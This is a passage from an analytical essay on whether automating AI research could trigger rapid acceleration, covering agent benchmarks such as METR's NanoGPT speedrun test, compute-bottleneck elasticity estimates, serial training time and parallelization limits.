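Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose doubts about rapid change the previous section described, are both on the core team, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the team's scepticism could have influenced the design. Even so, the papers seem to have been bad enough that a more sympathetic reviewer would also have rejected them. It is much less clear how far frontier AI depends on this kind of research. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, agents could speed it up a great deal even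 if they couldn't write a good conference paper.

### Can agents improve code that people have already optimised?

Even on work with a clear score, agents do much better when there are easy improvements left. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

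METR (2026) looked at a starting point with far less room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that a further one per cent speedup takes very roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

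METR then let six models work alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each run. For each model it calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value only below that budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of the two weakest models were noise. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speedup of about 1.5 per cent, about as much as one or two typical human contributions.

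According to METR, running a cheap agent repeatedly would add little because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They exhaust those quickly, so a second run mostly repeats the first one's search. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best models, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they were less useful for other models than human contributions.

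The dollar figures are uncertain. If one per cent costs $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's set-up probably also wasted money on experiments, though METR doubts that a cheaper one would have found much larger speedups. The test covers only agents working alone, and a person with an agent might do better than either alone. It also leaves out newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out.

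The interviews may be more informative than the horizons. Both contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and once an idea worked, they could usually carry it out quickly. In work like this, an assistant that only writes code faster would save little time compared with the large amount it would save if it could predict which ideas would fail.

### How long can people's judgment remain the limit?

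Amdahl's law limits progress only while some of the work stays at human speed, and that part has been shrinking. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its engineers' most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier, though another copy of Claude did the judging. Each time the human share halves, the ceiling doubles:

| Share of work that AI speeds up (p) | Speedup of the work if s = 10 | Ceiling, however fast AI becomes | Research speedup at the ceiling, by Redwood's formula |
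|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 3.8 |

This kind of ceiling disappears once AI does all the work. The last column also shows that the human share alone doesn't keep progress gradual. Even if people did only a tenth of the old work, the research speedup would stay below 3, but only because Redwood assumes that experiment compute also limits research.

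The limit would last only if research taste (choosing what to try and knowing when to give it up) and judging results, especially when there is no score, stayed with humans and took up a good part of researchers' time. Anthropic puts setting directions at a single-digit percentage of the work, which would imply a maximum speedup of more than tenfold. Companies could check such figures by recording how researchers spend their time, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

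The evidence on research taste is mixed, as models seem better at improving on a researcher's weak decisions than at matching good ones. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. That is quick improvement, but these moments were chosen because the researcher had made a mistake. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

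In another Anthropic experiment, agents designed all of their own experiments on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability, while two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had devised the score these agents were trying to raise, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they failed.

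Judging results may be the easier of the two to automate. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts but buried them among minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the agents' own reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

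People still supply the judgment. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's November findings, which was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. It would be risky to count on this limit lasting for many years, given how quickly the measured scores have risen. AI may not even need to match the best researchers' taste, because a laboratory can make up for mediocre choices by testing many more ideas, as long as it has the computing power.

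## Would a shortage of experiment compute hold automated researchers back?

If a developer switched on a million automated researchers tomorrow, each as good as its best employee, without expanding its data centres, nearly all the experiments they proposed would wait in a queue. The laboratory in the opening section's example, which can run only a hundred experiments a week, has the same problem.

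Tom Davidson sets out this argument in detail in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he mostly rejects it. The argument is that a huge staff of automated researchers could get more out of each experiment, but only until the experiments were as well designed as possible. Progress would then slow, because later discoveries would take more experiments than the same chips could run.

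### What laboratories spend on experiments

Developers spend far more on computing for research than on the training runs that produce their models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, with 9.6 per cent going to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

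Some of the rest paid for generating training data and for models that the companies never released, not for experiments. Spending also overstates how much computation the experiments used, because chips assigned to experiments sit idle more often, between runs or after a crash. But even if only half of the rest went to experiments, OpenAI still spent more than four times as much on them as on final training runs.

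Salaries are harder to compare because few developers report them separately. The Information, a news outlet, put OpenAI's at about $700 million in 2024, roughly a seventh of what the company spent on computing for research and development. According to Epoch AI, that computing bill was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spend around $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports of about $9.7 billion in total expenses in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models, and can't separate out staff costs.

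These budgets show that developers value experiments highly, but not that a shortage of chips would cap progress. A company can spend a lot on something it could partly do without if it had more of something else, so the argument depends on how far thinking can replace chips.

### The formula behind the disagreement

Economists often model this kind of trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

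Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is cognitive labour and K is experiment compute. Each equals 1 today, so L = 1,000 means a thousand times today's cognitive labour. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and at today's levels, 1 per cent more labour raises the pace by α per cent. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can substitute for the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

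If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The pace then approaches a ceiling of (1 − α)^(1/ρ), no matter how many researchers the developer adds or how clever they are. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes L^α × K^(1 − α), which has no ceiling, though each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

Suppose that labour and compute carry equal weight (α = 0.5), the chips stay the same (K = 1), and automation multiplies cognitive labour by a thousand (L = 1,000). For ρ = −0.2 and ρ = −0.5, the formula gives:

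Y = (0.5 × 1,000^−0.2 + 0.5)^−5 ≈ 10

Y = (0.5 × 1,000^−0.5 + 0.5)^−2 ≈ 3.8

The ceilings are 32 and 4. The table gives the pace of software progress for a wider range of values.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
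| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If hardware and software each supply half of progress, as in the opening section's example, software progress ten times as fast gives a research speedup of 5.5, while software progress 3.8 times as fast gives only 2.4. So with a thousand times the labour, progress stays within the gradual range if ρ is about −0.4 or lower, but not if ρ is −0.2. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about whether progress stays gradual because one thinks the elasticity is 0.67 and the other 0.83.

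We can't tell from experience so far which row of the table is right. With ten times the labour, every row gives a pace between 1.8 and 3.2, and according to the estimates in the previous section, AI hasn't yet multiplied labour by ten.

The weight α matters too, though people argue about it less. Davidson sets it to 0.5 because laboratories evidently want both more talented researchers and more chips. Compute's large share of research spending would support giving it a weight of two thirds, which would lower the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. A thousandfold increase in labour would then make software progress only about four times as fast.

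Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Forethought gives a range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to ceilings between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a 2014 study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that complementarity this strong would halt runaway software progress before efficiency had improved tenfold.

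### Two estimates from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They worked from how companies respond to prices. If chips become cheaper relative to staff and one can easily replace the other, a company should buy enough more chips that they take up a larger share of its budget. If it needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, it will buy only a few more chips, and their share of the budget will fall. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.

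On this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. An elasticity well above 1 means there is no ceiling and thinking can replace chips quite easily.

In a second version, they counted only experiments close in size to the biggest training runs as an input, because a small experiment may reveal little about a very large model. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments grew too.

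The estimates point in opposite directions because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The price of a given amount of computation fell steeply relative to wages, but the biggest models grew faster than the price fell, so experiments near their size cost more. Companies also spent a growing share of their research money on compute. That looks like a switch to the cheaper input if the input is computing power, but if the input is large experiments, companies were paying more for something they couldn't replace.

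The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the version with large experiments, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Once the calculation controls for training compute, only the number of employees varies. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed.

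The ratio also looks doubtful. They measured training compute by adding up the models that companies released, but Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on those models. One reader calculated that the method implied about $30 million of research computing at OpenAI over two years, although the company had reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. An undercount could bias the elasticity, but only if the share of compute it missed changed over time.

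Whitfill and Wu list other weaknesses. Their staff numbers include people outside research, they pieced together many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites, and they guessed which chips some companies used. They also treated all researchers as equally skilled, so the results can't show what smarter researchers would do.

Most of their checks gave similar results, including one that used only DeepMind, for which they had the best wage data. However, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the higher estimate to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1, which would imply a very high ceiling of about 300. The lower estimate is also uncertain. An elasticity of 0.74, which is two standard errors above it if we use the larger standard error, would allow software progress to go about seven times as fast.

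Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the version of their estimate based on raw computing power. If it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so reverses the conclusion. This is evidence that scale matters, but not that the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is close to zero.

### Can better thinking replace chips?

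Davidson's least controversial reply is that manufacturing studies are a poor guide to AI research. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Studies over longer periods tend to find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because businesses reorganise to use whichever is plentiful. Reorganising can take a business years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

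He also says that all that thinking would let researchers run smaller experiments to predict the results of larger ones, stop unpromising runs early, and make every layer of the software more efficient. They could also improve AI in ways that need little experiment compute, such as building better tools around a model. The amount of chip capacity that goes unused gives his reply some support. Denain and Wu assume that developers use only 15 to 35 per cent of their chips' theoretical capacity even in the main part of a training run, and point out that experiments usually use even less. Better engineering could recover some of the unused capacity without new hardware, but only once.

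Choosing better experiments might have a larger effect. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times as fast. The survey was tiny, but its question is more relevant than any factory measurement because the company would have the same number of researchers and the same chips.

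Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, higher than almost all the economic estimates. This range isn't independent evidence of a high ceiling, because he based it on his judgement of how high the ceiling could be. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite the bottleneck, AI could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware.

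In the online discussion of his essay, one reader challenged the formula itself with the example of a company that has today's researchers but whose only computer is a person with an abacus. With ρ = −0.5, the formula implies that all the chips in the world could make this company's research at most four times as fast, which is absurd. Because the formula treats labour and compute alike, it sets the same limit when compute is fixed and AI researchers are plentiful, and the reader saw no reason to trust it there either.

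The reader also found evidence against the bottleneck argument in the historical record. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the labour devoted to frontier research had grown by three or four at most. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly useless by now. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper, but that share has grown.

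Davidson agreed that this counts strongly against the simple version of the formula. He didn't think the abacus was a good counterexample, because a company in that position would gain almost nothing from hiring another researcher, whereas today's developers pay heavily for both researchers and chips. The historical point is much weaker if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, since that number probably hasn't grown much over the past decade and may have fallen. A company would have to spend ever more on computing just to keep running the same number.

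The reader's other thought experiment is harder to answer. It involves a laboratory with OpenAI's chips, whose researchers think ten times more slowly than people and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. This laboratory would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. If replacing its researchers with OpenAI's present staff would make a large difference, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefit of better researchers stopped at exactly the level people have reached. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against the large-experiment version, though not a decisive one. It gives good reason to expect some speedup from better researchers, but it doesn't show where the gains would run out.

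### Do the results of small experiments carry over?

Davidson's case depends heavily on small experiments. Henry Josephson wrote in a May 2025 guest post for Epoch AI that a crux is whether important improvements found on small models also work on large ones. If they don't, researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, and a developer has enough compute for only a few such tests at a time.

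Davidson doubts that large experiments are essential to improving algorithms. The biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments anyone can run near that size has fallen over the past ten years. He argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over that period, but it did not.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for that record. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced the improvements in a small modern model and measured how much extra computing power it then needed to reach the same performance.

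Most of the individual improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change of network design, gave a gain of about 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The total at small scale was still below 100 times after they added other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

They then trained models of different sizes, comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount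 of training data, which also matters more at large scale, cut it by a further factor of 3.7.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in total, or nearly twelve doublings. About ten of those doublings came from the two changes that depend on scale.

If this is right, much of the apparently steady software progress came from applying a few important discoveries to larger models. A developer that adopted the transformer but then kept its training runs the same size would have stopped getting extra efficiency gains from it. This weakens Davidson's argument from the past decade, because growing training runs would have kept measured efficiency rising even if a shortage of large experiments was slowing the search for new algorithms. It also means the historical rate of software progress probably overstates how quickly people alone could improve AI on fixed hardware, so automated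 researchers would be speeding up a slower process than that rate suggests.

The results also matter for how researchers find improvements, because an idea that becomes valuable at large scale may look mediocre in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some ideas make small models worse and large ones better. Small experiments have misled the field before. In 2020, researchers published a rule for how much data a model of a given size should be trained on. The rule was wrong, partly because they had derived it from models that were too small, and others published a better one in 2022.

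However, the study by Gundlach and colleagues is a partial counterexample. Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), which is tiny by commercial standards, yet they could see that the transformer's advantage was growing. Automated researchers could do the same by testing each idea at several small sizes and looking at the trend. A human team would find this tedious, but it might suit a large artificial workforce very well. Still, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one when extrapolated far.

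The 352-fold figure has the same weakness because it extrapolates from small models to far larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gains even if the difference between the trends is 25 per cent larger or smaller. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Their study ends in 2023, includes no experiments on training data, and leaves out the later gains from teaching models to reason at length. It makes a good case that scale mattered for the biggest discovery of that period, but a single discovery is weak evidence that the next will also depend on scale.

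### What if better software makes experiments cheaper?

The constant-elasticity formula describes a single moment. It gives the pace of research for the labour and compute available now, without allowing for what today's discoveries do to tomorrow's research. Another way to model research on a fixed stock of chips is to let each discovery make the chips go further:

g = c × A^(−β) × (A^e × K)^κ × (A^d × L)^λ

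In this formula, g is the growth rate of software quality and A is its current level. The chips that run experiments (K) and the chips that run AI researchers (L) both stay constant, and c is a constant that sets the starting speed. As software improves, β says how quickly ideas get harder to find, e how quickly experiments get cheaper, and d how quickly the AI researchers become more effective. The exponents κ and λ say how much research benefits from more experiments and more researchers. Growth speeds up by itself when

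κe + λd > β

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar general condition. Progress in algorithms accelerates without growth in outside inputs if a 1 per cent improvement raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 per cent, counting all the ways it helps.

Whether growth speeds up can depend on how much software progress reduces the compute needed per experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that κ and λ are both 0.5, d is 1 and β is 0.8. If the compute needed per experiment stays the same (e = 0), the left side is 0.5 and growth slows down. If it falls in step with software progress (e = 1), the left side is 1 and growth accelerates, even without any new chips.

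Whether e is closer to 0 or 1 depends on what researchers need to study. If software becomes twice as efficient and the developer uses the gain to train a more capable model, an experiment near that model's size takes as much of the data centre as before. The developer could instead study a model of fixed ability, which would need less computing power every month. That could work for quite a while, but eventually the fixed-ability model might be so unlike the best one that researchers could learn little about the best one from it.

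In the model, runaway growth on fixed hardware is possible even when compute and labour are poor substitutes, provided that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments fast enough compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that under poor substitution, such growth would require ideas to become easier to find, which they consider implausible, but their calculation holds the usefulness of each chip for experiments constant. If the necessary experiments keep needing less compute, both inputs grow, and the slower-growing one limits growth. Nobody has good measurements of e or d, so the model can't replace the missing estimate of ρ with better-known quantities.

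### Researchers and experiments need the same chips

Automated researchers also need computing power to run, which this section has left out so far, and a chip that is running a researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the computing power used to run AI as a possible bottleneck separate from experiment compute.

Suppose a developer has to use half of its experiment chips to run a workforce that multiplies cognitive labour by a thousand. In the constant-elasticity formula, K falls from 1 to 0.5. The pace of software progress drops from about 10 to 6 if ρ is −0.2, or from 3.8 to 1.9 if ρ is −0.5.

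A sensible developer would choose a smaller workforce. If it instead gave only a tenth of its chips to AI researchers and multiplied labour by 200, the paces would be about 6.7 and 3.2. The harder it is for thinking to replace experiments, the more of the data centre the developer should keep for experiments, so forecasts that assume it would fill the data centre with AI researchers are wrong about its incentives. Researchers and experiments compete less for chips as each researcher takes less compute to run.

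Models of automated research often leave out the choice between spending compute on agents and spending it on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can take over human research work, but leaves the question of how to divide compute among all its uses to future research. There is also little public data on how developers divide it. An investor's blog post, *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026), cites OpenAI's data to say that a single researcher's agents can use up to $2.5 million of computing a year. If this second-hand figure is roughly right, running agents already costs enough to be worth weighing against experiments. Cunningham and colleagues have asked developers to publish how much of their research spending goes on people, data, experiments and running AI for research.

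### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be to assign researchers' computing budgets at random. A laboratory could give some teams their normal budget and others a tenth or a hundredth of it, vary how much AI help each team gets, and compare what they discover. If thinking can replace compute, teams with small budgets and plenty of help should nearly keep up. Otherwise, the extra help should benefit them much less than it benefits teams with full budgets.

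The formula depends on the ratio of labour to compute, so a laboratory could test it by cutting compute budgets instead of multiplying its researchers by a thousand, which nobody can yet do. With equal weights, a team on a hundredth of its usual compute should work at about 6 per cent of its normal pace if ρ is −0.2, and about 3 per cent if ρ is −0.5. To detect that difference, the laboratory would need many teams and a reliable way of scoring discoveries, some of which take months to evaluate.

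The trial would also need a second stage, in which the laboratory tests the winning ideas in a large training run, because a team with a tiny budget might find many improvements that help only tiny models. Few organisations other than the leading developers could afford this. Developers may already have part of the answer in their own records, which should show how often ideas that succeeded in small tests also succeeded in large ones.

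Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity, but nobody appears to have published results from one. The closest recent work is METR's speedrun test, which didn't assign computing budgets at random. It therefore measures how good the agents are rather than how much a shortage of chips would hold back better ones.

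## Does the time that training runs take set the pace?

With more chips, a laboratory could run more experiments at once, but researchers often need the result of one experiment to decide what to try next. Suppose a line of research takes ten experiments in a row, each lasting two days and each with two possible outcomes that call for different follow-ups. The work takes 20 days, and adding researchers would not shorten it. The laboratory could finish in two days by running every possible follow-up at the same time as the first experiment, but it would need 1,023 experiments instead of ten and would use only ten of the results.

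The main training run is usually the biggest single source of serial time in AI development, because the network learns through a long series of small updates, each starting from the result of the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say these runs can take three months or more. Although the group includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, it found no direct evidence of how much slow steps like this limit progress.

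A simple case shows why they might. Suppose a developer spends three months on research and then three months on training. If research becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.3 months, and the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 3.3:

pace = 6 / (0.3 + 3) ≈ 1.8

Even instant research would only double the pace. This is Amdahl's law again, with training as the part that stays slow.

The calculation includes how many new models arrive each year, but not how much better each one is. The developer could instead keep the six-month cycle and put ten times as much research into every model. Slow training could therefore lead to fewer, larger steps instead of small ones, which would be worse for anyone trying to test models for danger.

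Developers can also research the next model while the current one trains. In the example, they would then produce a model every three months even without any speedup from AI, and faster research wouldn't shorten that interval.

### A thousand researchers for a day

A thousand researchers working for a day achieve much less than one researcher working for a thousand days. They duplicate each other's work, and none of them can build on results that don't exist yet. Economists represent this parallelisation penalty with an exponent below 1 on the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6:

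1,000^0.6 ≈ 63

On this assumption, the thousand researchers do in a day what one person would do in about two months. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the exponent's value, and the result depends heavily on it. An exponent of 0.4 would give 16 days' worth of work, and 0.8 would give 251.

One reply is that AI researchers will think faster than people as well as outnumber them, and faster thinking doesn't require anyone to divide up the work. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold experiment compute fixed and give cognitive labour a weight of one half, so the two changes affect the pace of software progress differently:

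30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8

30 times faster thinking: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. If the whole 900-fold increase in labour had come from extra researchers, progress would have been only 7.7 times as fast.

The reply is right about thinking but doesn't address waiting, which this formula leaves out. During a 90-day training run, a system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could do more than seven years' worth of human thinking, but it would still have to wait for the run to end to see how the finished model performs.

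### How many researchers can be useful at once?

An exponent below 1 makes each extra researcher less useful but never useless, so with enough researchers, research could go at any speed. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks this is implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds.

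Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology to the standard growth model. This means the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up work, coordinate and combine their results. Useful research effort is then whichever is smaller:

useful effort = min(research inputs, inputs that can work in parallel)

If a developer had a million automated researchers but could coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 would add nothing until the developer's coordination methods improved.

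The analysis assumes that AI has taken over AI research and that better algorithms let the same chips run more and more AI researchers. The outcome then depends on how quickly the limit on parallel work rises. If it keeps up with the supply of research effort, the usual forecasts of an explosion stand. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, only later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. The announcement in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) allows for this last case, saying the constraints could "delay, or even prevent" a singularity, meaning runaway technological growth.

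Trammell doesn't estimate how long the delay would be. He says hardly anyone has studied the quantity it depends on, and he still expects that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His analysis therefore shows that existing forecasts leave something out, but not whether they are wrong by a month or a decade.

Trammell also gives reasons to expect the limit to rise sharply when AI takes over. New copies of a model start out knowing everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But their similarity is also a weakness. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. METR's speedrun test supports this, since repeated runs of one agent mostly explored the same ideas. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more varied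 eventually, but variety wouldn't shorten an experiment whose computations depend on earlier ones. Shortening it would require faster chips or some other technical advance.

He proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He suggests the NanoGPT speedrun as one such problem. It would be a good test of coordination, but a speedrun model trains in under two minutes, so the results would be little guide to research in which a training run takes months.

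### What it costs to shorten a training run

Developers usually put gains in training efficiency toward more capable models, but they could use some of those gains to finish training sooner. In its analysis of a software intelligence explosion, Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain. A developer could use part of it to make training three times faster, cutting a two-month run to about 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

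Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress. It assumes that AI does all the research and that progress would accelerate if new models needed no training. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, the developer also has to halve the training time, which uses up one more doubling. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios, such as one in which the developer needs two doublings instead of one.

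This estimate assumes that a run needing half the computation takes half the time, which isn't always true. An efficiency gain that lets a network learn from fewer updates shortens the run, but one that reduces the computation in each update shortens it only if the chips can also finish each update sooner. Forethought accepts that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't spread training over enough chips.

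Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model of what happens if full automation arrives before developers have shortened their training runs. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite software quality. Real progress would hit other limits first, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
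|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With 100-day runs, the explosion takes more than three times as long. Forethought concludes that it would be unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or developers found large improvements that needed no retraining.

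Part of this slowdown comes from having less compute for research, rather than from waiting. In the version with retraining, half of the chips train the model, so only half do research. Halving the research compute would roughly double the time by itself, which explains nearly all of the slowdown when the first run lasts 30 days. On the other hand, the developer in the spreadsheet keeps training the same model as its algorithms improve, and starting again each time would presumably take longer.

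The gap between 20 per cent and threefold depends mostly on how suddenly automation arrives. If AI takes over research gradually, developers have time to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Davidson and Houlden later included this gradual scenario in a larger set of simulations. They had estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. Accounting for retraining time changed these estimates by no more than two percentage points. But they assumed that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, so their results don't cover cases where it doesn't.

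There is little sign that developers have begun to shorten their longest training runs. Forethought put the length at about three months in March 2025, and Chan and colleagues put it at three months or more in September 2026. This is only weak evidence against the reply, because developers choose how long their runs last. While progress is only modestly faster than before, a developer may gain more from a better model than from one finished sooner. It would have a much stronger reason to hurry if its model would be out of date within weeks.

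### Improving a model without starting again

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Forethought cites an analysis which found that a single post-training improvement often helped as much in a particular field as using five times the training compute, and occasionally up to 100 times. Better tools, better instructions and software that makes the model cheaper to run can all take effect the same day. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as one way around long training runs, but consider it unclear how far it can go.

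Post-training also takes serial time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever worked. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but training can't use an attempt until it finishes. If each round of attempts and training takes a day, a hundred rounds take more than three months unless the developer overlaps them. This delay could grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

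Release dates give some idea of how much developers already rely on such shortcuts. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that the usual gap between frontier models was one to two years, of which training took about three months. If training stayed at three months and everything else became instant, new models would arrive four to eight times as often. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026, so the gap between its numbered generations fell from 29 months to 13. By the same reasoning, starting from a 13-month gap, new models could arrive a little over four times as often.

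Smaller updates arrive much more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. Some of these gaps are shorter than a three-month training run, so Anthropic must have overlapped its training runs, used shorter ones or improved models it already had. Release dates don't show which of these it did. They also don't show when a model began to help with research, because developers use new models internally before release.

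### A ceiling or a delay?

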